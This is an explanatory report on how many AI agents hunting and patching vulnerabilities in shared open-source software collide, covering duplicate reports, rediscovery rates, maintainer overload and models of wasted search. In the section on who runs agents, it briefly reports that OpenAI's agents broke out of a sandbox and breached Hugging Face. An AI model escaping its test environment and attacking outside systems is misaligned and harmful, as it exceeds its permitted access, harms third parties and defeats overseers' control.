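# Coordination failures when many AI agents probe and patch the same shared systems

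## What are AI agents doing to shared software and networks?

AI agents now search for security flaws in much of the software that companies and governments depend on, and other agents write and install patches. An agent is a program, today usually built around a language model, that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. The flaws, called vulnerabilities, let someone do what a system's owner means to prevent. Probing means examining code or a live system for vulnerabilities, by anyone and for any purpose. Many organisations run these agents on the same targets at once, and few know what the others are doing. Agents can therefore repeat or undo one another's work, and a defender's agent can look like an attacker's.

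### Why the targets overlap

Most companies build their software by combining their own code with open-source components, which anyone may read, copy and change. One such component is curl, a program and library for moving data across the internet. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, its lead developer, Stenberg (2026), says curl has "many billion installations" and depicts a typical modern program as some custom code together with more than a dozen components. A flaw in curl can reach every product that contains the affected version, though some never run the faulty code. Anyone with an AI agent and a copy of the source code can look for such flaws.

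Several parties also work on the same network when its owner buys protection from more than one supplier. A hospital might use one company's product to block malicious programs on its laptops and another's to list machines that lack updates, while a hired testing firm tries to break in. Each leaves traces in the records the others examine, and some change settings the others rely on.

### The life of a vulnerability

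The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which looks after open-source projects such as the server-management system Kubernetes, divides the work on a flaw into scanning, triage, making and releasing fixes, and installing them. Different people handle each stage.

To find flaws in a library like curl, an outside researcher, a company or one of the project's own developers has an agent examine the source code. The agent returns a candidate, a piece of code that the model has marked as exploitable, perhaps wrongly. A careful finder then produces a proof of concept, which is code that demonstrates the flaw, and checks everything before sending a report. CNCF warns finders that maintainers will give low priority to a report without a proof of concept.

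The finder of a flaw reports it to the maintainers, who decide what changes enter the project. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells them privately and publishes at an agreed time. Until then, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret, which is called an embargo. The use of AI to find flaws has reopened debate about this custom.

A maintainer then triages the report, checking whether it is valid, how serious the flaw is and whether somebody has already submitted it. Validity often depends on context. CNCF gives the example of a report showing that a program can take privileged actions, when the program already requires full administrator rights to run. The report may be technically correct, but it describes no vulnerability. Stenberg estimates that triage takes hours to days per report and finds that better reports take longer, because nobody can dismiss them at a glance.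 Once he has confirmed a flaw, the fix is usually quick.

The developer responsible for the affected code then writes a patch, a change meant to remove the vulnerability. An agent may draft the patch, but the developer who submits it remains accountable for it. The maintainers release a new version and describe what they fixed. The flaw usually gets a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue whose entries are called CVEs.

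At this point most users are no safer than before. Companies whose products contain the library must adopt the new version and release updates, which administrators or automatic updaters must then install. Attackers also read the announcements. An agent from the security firm Hacktron AI, working without human direction, found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's threat researchers saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw within four days of its public disclosure, and five more groups within seven.

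Faster scanning has moved the delay to later stages of this process. According to CNCF, many projects are now stuck at triage, while Kubernetes, which has more developed procedures than most, has begun to stall at making and releasing fixes. CNCF's contributors expect the later stages to be delayed next.

### Who ran agents in 2026, and how much they found

The AI laboratories were the most visible finders of vulnerabilities. In March, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) described how Anthropic's model Claude found 22 vulnerabilities in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity. In April, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, giving selected companies and open-source groups its Mythos model to search critical software. OpenAI's Daybreak and Microsoft's MDASH followed in May. On CyberGym, an academic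 test of vulnerability finding, the models' success rate rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

Software companies also search their own products. Microsoft's July update fixed a record 622 flaws, a surge the company credited to AI discovery, and Oracle's fixed 1,449, up from 309 in July 2025 (The Next Web, *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited*, 2026). Security firms run agents too, some on a small scale. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a German service, run by Cornelißen's own site, that has reported 120 findings to 15 open-source projects; 80% of the findings have been fixed. Lone researchers need little training. CNCF says it is trivial for a non-expert to find a real vulnerability, and just as trivial to produce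 a convincing report of a fake one.

Attackers use the same kind of model. In May 2026 Google announced that it had for the first time seen an attacker with a zero-day exploit (one for a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about) that it believes was made with AI. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* lists state-sponsored groups from China, North Korea and Russia among those using AI for vulnerability research. Agents can also attack systems without anyone directing them to. The Next Web notes that OpenAI has confirmed its agents broke out of a sandbox (a closed test environment) and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

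Published vulnerabilities have risen steeply in the same period. Google's researchers counted 5,045 in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, Greig reports. The year's total had reached 93,450 CVEs by 9 November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

It is harder to say how many of these vulnerabilities AI found. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) combined two public lists and counted 1,061 vulnerabilities attributed to AI-assisted discovery. That is probably an undercount, because it relies on public credit to the AI, which companies need not give when they find flaws in their own products. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 (1.3%), about the same rate as for all vulnerabilities. That share may still grow, since evidence of exploitation often appears long after a vulnerability is published.

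Anthropic publishes the most detailed account of a single large search. The table compares its counts from May with those as of 2 November. The November counts come from Anthropic (2026), except the number of projects, which comes from Cornelißen. The May counts come from Coopersmith (2026), who relayed them to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, except the number of candidates, which comes from VulnCheck.

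| Anthropic's search of open-source software | May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reports sent to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Findings with a patch | 97 | 629 |

The share of reports with a patch doubled between the two dates, from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched reports roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Some of those will never need a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the November reports straight to maintainers and cautions that they may contain false positives. Projects can now opt in to direct reporting through Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), which sends them the model's reports immediately, without human review, so the projects have to check the reports themselves.

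Outside firms reviewed 6,376 of the candidates and confirmed 94.2% as valid. Cornelißen points out that this rate covers only about 17% of all findings and counts duplicates as valid. It can therefore include findings that give maintainers no new information. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, reports a much lower number of repairs, 217. According to Cornelißen, this is because VulnCheck counted entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, while the figure of 629 includes every finding for which the maintainers have since published a fix, whether or not they answered the report.

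Checking findings before sending them greatly reduces the load on maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot of MDASH in which Microsoft and the code-hosting site GitHub cut thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six projects.

### Four ways in which agents collide

Even a well-checked report may be the third on the same flaw. Collisions between agents take four main forms.

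- *Duplicated probing* happens when several parties search the same code and find the same things. The security firm AISLE discovered a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported the same flaw, according to VulnCheck.
- *Interference* is one agent's action spoiling the action, or the view of the system, of another. For example, an agent restarts a server to complete an update and wipes the traces of a break-in that a second agent was collecting from its memory.
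- A *patch conflict* arises when two repairs will not go in together, or break something when they do. Suppose two agents cure one flaw in different files, each by stripping a dangerous character from the user's input. With both patches in place, the program may strip characters that it needs.
- *Misattribution* means assigning an action to the wrong agent, operator or purpose. A bank's monitoring agent might class a hired tester's agent as a criminal's and cut off the office that the tester is working from.

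When two parties find the same flaw independently, which is called rediscovery, the maintainer gets a duplicate report. If both also send patches, the patches may conflict. How common these problems are depends on how often rediscovery happens.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a technical report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, classifies the failures of groups of agents by what the agents want. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but cannot align their behaviour to reach it. In conflict, agents with different goals end up with an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. In collusion, agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete, as when the pricing programs of rival sellers together keep prices high.

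Hammond and colleagues use a strict test for a common goal. Members of a team that wins or loses as a whole share one, but two agents that want the same prize do not, because only one can win. Bug hunting often resembles a contest for a prize. Many companies pay a bounty for a reported flaw, usually to the first person who reports it, so two hunters who both want the software fixed still have a reason to hide where they are looking. Hammond and colleagues allow that miscoordination can also occur where interests overlap substantially without being identical, and most collisions between defenders fit that description. An attacker's agent and a defender's agent have opposed aims, so a clash between them is ordinary conflict. Collusion plays little part in any of the four failures.

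The classification matters because it affects which remedies can work. Agents that want the same outcome have no motive to mislead one another, so one can announce what it will do and the rest can plan around it. Security teams have long done something like this, called deconfliction, in which they tell other parties what they are doing, or check with them first, so that their actions don't interfere with each other. A clearinghouse applies the idea to findings by collecting them from many parties, merging the duplicates and passing the result to those who can act on it. Sharing the same information with opponents does harm, since a list of unrepaired flaws is as useful to an attacker as to a maintainer, so any exchange among defenders has to keep that list from leaking.

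On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration file to Falcon, its product for detecting attacks on customers' computers. Windows machines that loaded the file crashed, about 8.5 million of them by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines, hospitals and banks lost systems the same day. The damage was so wide because so many organisations ran Falcon, but the crash didn't depend on a conflict with other software. A computer with no other security tool would have crashed too. Hammond and colleagues exclude any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, and by that rule the outage was not a coordination failure. The remedies for such a fault are better testing and release to a few customers first, and advance notice to other security companies would have changed little.

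The boundary is less clear when many organisations run separate agents on the same underlying model. Hammond and colleagues list homogeneity, and the correlated failures that come with it, among the risks of networks of agents. Agents that share a model could all miss the same flaw, much as every copy of Falcon failed on the same file. They could also duplicate each other's probing by searching the same places and reporting the same flaws.

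## How often do separate agents find the same flaw?

Before AI agents, the best public estimates were that a second party found between 6% and 22% of serious flaws within about a year. Maintainers in 2026 describe more duplicates than that, often arriving within days, but none has published a count. In controlled tests, different models searching the same code return mostly different findings, which seems to conflict with the maintainers' accounts. They can both be true, because a flaw that each agent finds only occasionally will still reach the maintainers twice once enough people are looking.

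### Estimates made before AI agents

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) reviews the early figures, which were by-products of research on other questions. In 2005 Andy Ozment found that Microsoft's security bulletins credited more than one finder just under 8% of the time. A 2013 study of bounty programmes put the rate at 4.6% for Google's Chrome browser, and a later simulation gave 9% for immature software and under 1% for well-tested code.

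Herr and his co-authors built a much larger dataset from the bug records of four widely used programs. They included flaws rated high or critical, and for OpenSSL also those rated medium. A flaw counted as rediscovered if at least two different parties had reported it. The rediscovery rate is the share of all flaws in the sample that were rediscovered, so a flaw with ten duplicate reports counts once.

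| Software | Period | Flaws in sample | Reported by more than one party | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The OpenSSL figure is almost certainly too low. A Google researcher and a Finnish security firm discovered Heartbleed, the library's most notorious flaw, within days of each other in 2014, yet OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher. The other rates are probably too low as well, because people stop reporting a flaw once it is public. Restricting the count to serious flaws also affects the rates. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes, gave the researchers internal figures showing duplicates for 16.9% of flaws in the most severe of its five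 tiers and for 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two.

An earlier version of the study had higher numbers, reported as 15% to 20% in The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. The researchers had trusted the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's bug tracker, but some of those marked flaws that the same person, or Google's automated testing system, had reported twice. Anyone who counts duplicates from AI agents will face the same problem, since a single user can run an agent many times.

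Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied flaws that their finders had kept secret. Their publisher, the American research organisation RAND, had obtained records of 207 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) from a private group it calls BUSBY, covering 2002 to 2016. Outsiders found and published about 40% of the flaws over those fourteen years. Ablon and Bogart also calculated what share of the collection an owner would discard each time if they regularly removed published flaws. The median was 5.76% for yearly removals and 0.87% for removals every 90 days. For comparison, Herr and colleagues found that 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws had a second report within three months.

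Much of the gap comes from what each team counted as a collision. In the bug-tracker data, a collision was any flaw that two parties reported to the software's maker. In the RAND data, a collision occurred only when somebody published a flaw that BUSBY already held, so flaws found by two groups that both kept quiet weren't counted. The kinds of flaws also differed. BUSBY collected flaws that were useful for breaking into systems, about 60% of them in closed-source products. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private hunters look for different flaws than public hunters do and use different methods. Someone has already chosen to report each flaw in a bug tracker, which makes a second report more likely. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* also cautions that the BUSBY dataset is small and may be idiosyncratic.

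The choice of calculation also explains some of the difference. Ablon and Bogart separately estimated that a flaw stays secret for an average of 6.9 years. Their model assumes a constant risk of disclosure, so that average means about 13.5% of flaws become public each year. This is more than twice the 5.76% that people usually quote, and it falls inside the range from the bug trackers. The 5.76% figure is probably lower because its total includes exploits of unknown status, while the lifetime estimate uses only the 127 exploits known to be either still secret or public.

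### What maintainers reported in 2026

The evidence about AI agents comes mostly from people who handle security reports for large open-source projects. *Security bugs*, the Linux kernel's guidance for reporting flaws, tells people who used AI to treat their findings as public, because in the security team's experience such bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026) quotes a message in which Torvalds, who created the kernel and leads its development, complained of "enormous duplication". He wrote that private reporting makes it worse because reporters cannot see what others have sent.

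Similar accounts appeared in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a thread on the public mailing list oss-security. Clemens Lang of the Linux company Red Hat had seen several independent groups use large language models (LLMs) and report the same issue while it was still under embargo. In reply, the kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman (Greg KH, 2026) wrote that different groups report the same kernel flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, gave the only proportion, estimating that people report "maybe a third" of valid security bugs more than once.

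None of these statements is a count. The kernel team and Torvalds describe what they have seen without giving a number of flaws. Lang and Kroah-Hartman show that duplicates arrive quickly, but they don't say how often they occur. Bagnall's figure of one third is a rough estimate by someone who handles the reports. Still, the accounts agree, and they come from people who work on separate projects and have no product to sell.

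Even if Samba's rediscovery rate is a third, that does not prove a large rise. The figure covers valid security bugs of every severity, and Bugcrowd's rate for its middle tiers was already above a quarter before AI agents existed. Stenberg says new findings tend to be less serious than old ones. If minor flaws are still rediscovered more often than serious ones, as in Bugcrowd's data, a shift towards minor flaws would by itself raise the rediscovery rate.

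The speed of the duplicates is better evidence of a change. Fast duplicates used to be uncommon. Only 6.9% of Chrome's serious flaws had a second report within a month, although more second reports came in the first week than in any later period that Herr and colleagues charted. On Android, the average gap between first and second reports was almost a month and a half. A project that fixes a flaw in a few days leaves little time for a duplicate to arrive, so if such projects now get duplicates regularly, many more people must be finding the same flaws.

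ROI AI (2026), writing in the thread from a company's sales address, disagreed and said it had seen little evidence of duplicates. It had sent "a dozen or so" reports to one major project, and nobody had yet called any of them invalid or duplicate. If a third of flaws are reported twice, one report in four is a repeat, and a set of twelve reports would contain no repeats only about 3% of the time. ROI AI's experience would therefore suggest a lower duplicate rate if the project had answered every report. Bachmeyer (2026) replied that it probably had not, since many projects now discard AI-written submissions without telling the sender.

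### Why separate agents converge

Torvalds blames duplicates on shared tools, as does Stenberg for those at curl. This cause is older than language models. Several of Chrome's duplicates before 2017 involved fuzzers, programs that feed random data to software until it crashes, which anyone could run. Ablon and Bogart pointed out that researchers could often find the same flaw, even a deeply buried one, if many of them used the same technique. A language model now gives the same technique to everyone who pays for access.

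Attackers also rediscover flaws, but no published figures count these rediscoveries because attackers don't send reports. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) argues that attackers can get the same findings by asking their own model. He bases this on his experience as a former lead of the Go programming language's security team and gives no data on how often attackers do this.

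Similar prompts also make agents more likely to find the same flaws. In a message that Greg KH quotes, Bachmeyer advised maintainers to assume that any model will give similar results to anyone who asks a similar question. Most people looking for flaws ask much the same thing. The security company Semgrep, for example, used the prompt "find the vulnerability in this file" in its own tests and called it naive.

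Hunters also find the same flaws because they choose the same targets. They favor widely used software, and they follow one another. Herr and colleagues give the example of two well-known researchers who kept publishing flaws in Microsoft's malware scanner, which showed others that the scanner was a good place to look. In 2026 Stenberg listed 28 projects that face a flood of reports, among them Firefox, Git, Python and Wireshark. When a new model is released, many people probably return to the same projects in the same week, which would help explain duplicates that arrive on the same day.

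People who use different models can also find the same flaw if the models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers on large sets of test questions and found that they often gave the same wrong answer. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors tended to match. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. If the models had picked at random among the nine wrong options, the most popular one should have drawn about 23% of the models. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 chose the same wrong answer.

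In security work, a shared error would be a false alarm that several models raise, or a real flaw that they all overlook. The evidence from test questions applies only weakly here, because models that get a question wrong have only nine wrong options to choose from, while a large program has thousands of places where a model could imagine a flaw. Bagnall has seen no sign of shared false alarms at Samba, where the invalid reports have so far all been invalid in different ways. Most of the duplicates that maintainers complain about are real bugs, which two agents can both find without sharing an error.

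### Tests in which the findings differ

If sharing a model were enough to cause duplicates, repeated runs of one model should find the same flaws. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this by Snyk, a company that sells code scanners. The test used ten small JavaScript web applications in which Snyk's conventional scanner, which follows fixed rules and gives the same output every time, had listed 44 findings. Five configurations of Anthropic's Claude, using three models at different effort settings, searched each application five times with an identical prompt. This made 250 model runs, in addition to 50 runs of the scanner.

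When Claude reported something on the scanner's list, it usually did so in every run. Counting each configuration separately, 134 of 158 such findings (85%) appeared in all five runs. Claude's 161 findings that were not on the list were much less consistent, with 80 appearing in only one run and 22 in all five. The number of these findings also varied widely by configuration. Opus 4.6 on its medium setting produced five, none of which appeared in only one run, while Sonnet 4.6 on the same setting produced 60, of which 37 appeared in only one run.

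The scoring partly explains the contrast. A finding matched the list if it named the right type of flaw, wherever in the application Claude had placed it. An extra finding counted as repeated only if the type, file and line were all the same, so the same flaw reported at a neighbouring line counted as new. The extra findings were not all false. In one application, all 25 runs reported a database flaw that Snyk's scanner had missed and that Tal and colleagues think is probably real. In another, all 25 raised the same false alarm, a database flaw in a function that only printed text, though every run used a model from the same family.

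Tal and colleagues had in mind a developer who wants the same answer from every scan, for whom 80 one-off findings out of 161 is a poor result. If five different people had each done one of the runs and sent in every extra finding, the maintainers would have received 355 reports about 161 issues, and at least two people would have reported each of 81 issues, or half. Claude missed many of the findings on the scanner's list, but all five people would have reported 85% of the ones it found.

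Small applications exaggerate this overlap because they give an agent few places to look, and the largest one tested had fewer than 400 lines of JavaScript. *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026) reports a less controlled test by Contrast Security, another vendor. Its staff ran one AI scanner three times on identical code, and the scanner reproduced 17% of its findings, while three different scanners agreed on 5% of findings.

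Changing the model lowers agreement in other tests as well. The security company Echo gave three widely used open-source projects to Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, with the same instructions and the same checks afterwards. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 121 distinct issues survived the checks. All three models found one of them, two models found 20, and only one model found each of the other 100. Herr and colleagues' measure counts every issue with more than one finder, which gives 21 of the 121, or a rediscovery rate of 17%. That is higher than the 12.7% rate from the years before AI, even with only three searchers using different models, although Echo's issues included minor ones.

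Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) ran five models eight times each on two files, each containing a known operating-system flaw, which helps separate the effect of the model from that of chance. For the first flaw, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-plus named the right function in all eight runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 missed it every time. For the second, Opus named the right function seven times and Qwen once. In most of these runs the right function was not the model's main finding, and two flaws are a very small sample. But the results suggest that people using the same model will tend to find the same flaws, and that switching models may reveal others.

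How often separate agents find the same flaw also depends on its type. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) found significant differences between types in how often people rediscover them in Firefox and in Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome. In Tal and colleagues' test, every configuration found all the listed cases in which a program would run an attacker's commands, and all the passwords left in the code. For missing limits on how much memory or time a request may use, configurations found between 8% and 48% of the cases. Duplicate reports should therefore be more common for familiar types of flaw.

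### Why unsteady results still produce duplicates

Tests compare two or three agents, or a handful of runs, while a popular project may have hundreds of people searching it. The difference in numbers is enough to reconcile the tests with what maintainers describe. Suppose that *n* people search the same code independently, and that each has the same chance *p* of finding and reporting a particular flaw. The probability that the maintainers hear of it at least twice is

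1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

The second term is the chance that nobody reports the flaw, and the third is the chance that exactly one person does.

| Chance that one person reports the flaw | 2 people searching | 5 people | 20 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.7% | 26% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 2.3% | 26% | 96% |
| 20% | 4% | 26% | 93% | almost 100% |

If each run has roughly a 20% chance of finding a particular flaw, two people who run an agent once each will both find it only about 4% of the time. If they compared results, they might reasonably conclude that their agents were finding different things. With twenty people searching, though, the maintainers would almost certainly receive more than one report of it. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms, but there are many more ways to be wrong about a piece of code than to be right, so any particular mistake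 is unlikely to recur. That fits Bagnall's experience at Samba.

The calculation is too simple because the chance of finding a flaw depends on the model. If Semgrep's result for the first flaw holds generally, a hundred users of Opus 4.6 would produce no duplicates of it from whole-file searches, while a few users of Qwen might produce several. The number of duplicates depends on how many people run a model that can find the flaw, and duplicates become more common as users gather on a few leading models.

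Nobody knows how many people are searching a given project, or how they divide their attention within it. The Linux kernel developers complain about duplicate reports, but they also describe AI as an efficient way to find bugs in rarely explored areas of the code. Someone searching those areas could send a dozen reports and never hear of a duplicate, even while the project's security list receives many duplicate reports about more heavily searched parts.

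## What does duplicated searching cost?

When agents search the same code without coordinating, they waste computing on code that has already been covered and send maintainers the same finding several times. Whoever runs the agent pays for the search, but maintainers do the triage, often unpaid, and triage is far more expensive. Stenberg quotes an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line business application cost $315 and returned 3,560 findings. If an engineer spent half an hour on each finding, checking them all would cost $128,000, about 400 times the price of the scan. Contrast sells security tools and chose the example, but its estimate would have to be hundreds of times too high for the search to cost more than the triage.

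### How much of the search is wasted

A standard formula from probability theory gives a first estimate. Suppose a program contains *N* flaws, all equally easy to find, and each of *k* agents finds one of them at random. Any one agent misses a particular flaw with probability 1 − 1/*N*, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − 1/*N*)ᵏ. The expected number of distinct flaws found is therefore

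*N*(1 − (1 − 1/*N*)ᵏ)

If 100 agents each find one of 100 flaws without coordinating, they will find about 63 different flaws, and the other 37 finds will be repeats. If they divided the flaws among themselves, they would find all 100. Small groups duplicate much less work. Ten agents searching for the same 100 flaws would find between nine and ten different ones on average.

Some flaws are easier to find than others, which increases the waste. If each agent finds one flaw, and that flaw is *i* with probability *pᵢ*, the expected number of distinct flaws found by *k* agents is the sum of 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ᵏ over all the flaws. In the table, there are still 100 agents and 100 flaws, but ten of the flaws are easier to find than the other 90.

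| Share of finds that fall on the ten easiest flaws | Distinct flaws found | Repeats | Found among the 90 harder flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (all equally easy) | 63 | 37 | 57 |
| 50% | 48 | 52 | 38 |
| 80% | 28 | 72 | 18 |

In the last row, nearly three quarters of the effort goes into repeats, and the agents leave 72 of the harder flaws untouched.

Real agents can go on searching after their first find. In *Parallel Exhaustive Search without Coordination*, Fraigniaud, Korman and Rodeh (2015) worked out how much a group loses over a long search if its members cannot communicate. They imagined a treasure in one of an endless row of boxes, with the boxes ordered so that a treasure in an early box is more urgent to find. Each searcher opens one box at a time and remembers which it has opened. If *k* searchers share out the boxes, they find the treasure *k* times as fast as one searcher would.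 If they all start at the first box and work along the row, they open the same boxes at the same time and are no faster than one.

Searchers who can't communicate do best by choosing partly at random. In the method that Fraigniaud and his co-authors propose, each searcher opens two boxes picked at random from the first *k* + 1, then two more that it has not yet opened from the first 2(*k* + 1), and so on along the row. Its speed compared with a single searcher is

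(*k*/4)(1 + 1/*k*)²

and they proved that no method without communication can do better. Two searchers are only 1.125 times as fast as one, and three are 1.33 times as fast. A hundred are about 25 times as fast, so a large group loses roughly three quarters of its effort. Korman and Rodeh (2017), in *Parallel Search with no Coordination*, found a similar limit for searchers who know only which boxes are likelier than others. Their method needs at most about four times as long as a fully coordinated search, plus a small constant.

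Fraigniaud and his co-authors consider this a fairly small loss, because a plan that assigns boxes to searchers is fragile. If one searcher crashes, nobody opens its boxes, and the treasure may be in one of them. If the searchers choose boxes at random, the remaining ones eventually find the treasure.

The result assumes that there is one treasure, that opening the right box always reveals it, and that every searcher follows the same method, designed for the actual size of the group. Bug hunting does not meet these assumptions. People who run agents on curl don't know how many others are doing so and don't deliberately spread out, which should make the waste larger than the theory predicts. But an agent often looks at faulty code and misses the flaw, as the repeated runs in the previous section showed, so a second look at the same file is not wholly wasted.

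### Why more machines find few new flaws

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how much extra searching helps by running two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. Extra machines found the same flaws much sooner. In one set of programs, 512 machines would take less than a minute to find the flaws that took a single machine five hours and forty minutes. But within a fixed time, each additional flaw required multiplying the number of machines. Finding one more flaw in a day might take twice as many machines, and the next one twice as many again.

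Böhme and Falk explain this with the sum above, counting each test input as a draw. Inputs soon find the flaws with a high *pᵢ*. The remaining flaws have such a low *pᵢ* that almost every further input finds nothing new.

They assumed that all the machines run the same fuzzer and instantly share every useful input without overhead. They simulated a large cluster by taking records of ordinary runs and compressing the timescale, as if the fuzzer had generated its inputs faster. Their results therefore describe perfectly coordinated machines, and real ones would do worse. Even if agents stopped duplicating one another's work, the computing needed to find each new flaw would still grow exponentially, because each remaining flaw is harder to reach than the last.

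A different kind of searcher may help more than another copy of the same one. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) modelled four ways of searching for flaws. It projected that the simplest type of fuzzer would stop finding flaws after a few months, while the three more creative methods would still be finding new ones after ten years. This projection is consistent with Echo's test, in which three language models found mostly different flaws.

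### What a duplicate costs a maintainer

In May 2026, Torvalds complained about duplicate reports and called the Linux kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable". Maintainers were spending their time on duplicates and on telling bug reporters about fixes made weeks earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. In March, Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel maintainer, had said the list was getting five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week two years earlier. That is at least eleven times as many, and most of the reports were valid.

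Estimates of the time maintainers spend on each report vary widely. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, estimates two to eight hours in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*. A maintainer of the image-processing program ImageMagick needs 30 minutes to an hour just to read and understand a report. A duplicate should take less time than a new flaw, since the maintainer can stop after recognising it. But recognising it can be slow, because two people may describe the same faulty line through different symptoms.

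If a quarter of the kernel's reports were repeats, as Bagnall's estimate for Samba implies, the list would get roughly one to three repeats a day. At the ImageMagick maintainer's pace, handling them would take roughly 40 minutes to two and a half hours a day and reveal no new flaws. Reporters can easily avoid some repeats by checking whether the current version of the code already fixes the bug.

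Duplicates and junk reports are separate burdens, as curl's history shows. In 2025 curl paid bounties, and by Stenberg's estimate fewer than 5% of the reports were legitimate. Many described functions that did not exist or crashes that did not happen. The project ended the bounty on 1 February 2026 and left HackerOne, which ran its reporting system, but found the alternatives worse and returned in March without the payments. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that junk was no longer a problem. The team was confirming 15% to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI, and many of the rest identified ordinary bugs. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and they now included very detailed duplicates that he thinks people could not have written by hand.

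If those estimates are right, the number of real vulnerabilities reported per month had risen at least sixfold, so better reports meant more work. Ending the bounty clearly didn't stop people from submitting reports, but it is hard to tell how much it improved their quality, because the models were improving over the same months.

The pressure on curl kept growing. In the week before 24 October, the project received about ten new reports a day, and Stenberg spent most of the week sorting, fixing and dismissing them (*Daniel's week, October 24, 2026*). From 26 October, the project began asking people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public and only serious ones in private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) attributes the change entirely to the "avalanche" of reports and says that over 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity. Public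 reports also let bug hunters see what others have already sent.

Some reports come from searches that maintainers have agreed to. On 5 November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which curl had joined, sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. The curl team accepted five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Stenberg (2026) remarks in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that if the project had not asked for the scan, other people would probably have found these flaws and reported them separately. By that reasoning, one large search by agreement with the maintainers could replace many small ones. But the maintainers still have 45 findings to check at once, and their workload does not fall if other hunters keep searching.

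The overload also does harm that a count of hours misses. Shubham Shah, a well-known security researcher, complains that organisations now take far longer to review legitimate reports, and doubts he will keep sending original research to some programmes he has helped for a decade. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* predicts that some experienced hunters will move to private research or invitation-only bounties. If they do, open programmes will lose the people whose findings are least likely to be duplicates. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reports on a Linux Foundation survey which found that poor AI submissions affected the largest projects worst, and that maintainers of those projects named burnout as their main concern.

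### Checking findings before sending them

In the MDASH pilot, which Wolf and Cochran described, GitHub and Microsoft moved the checking to the organisation that runs the agent and sent out only 99 reports. *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, reports that a Microsoft model scanned the code and GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked by hand that each remaining problem was real and worked out a fix. The maintainers heard about a problem only after these steps. The manual checks took about two days per project.

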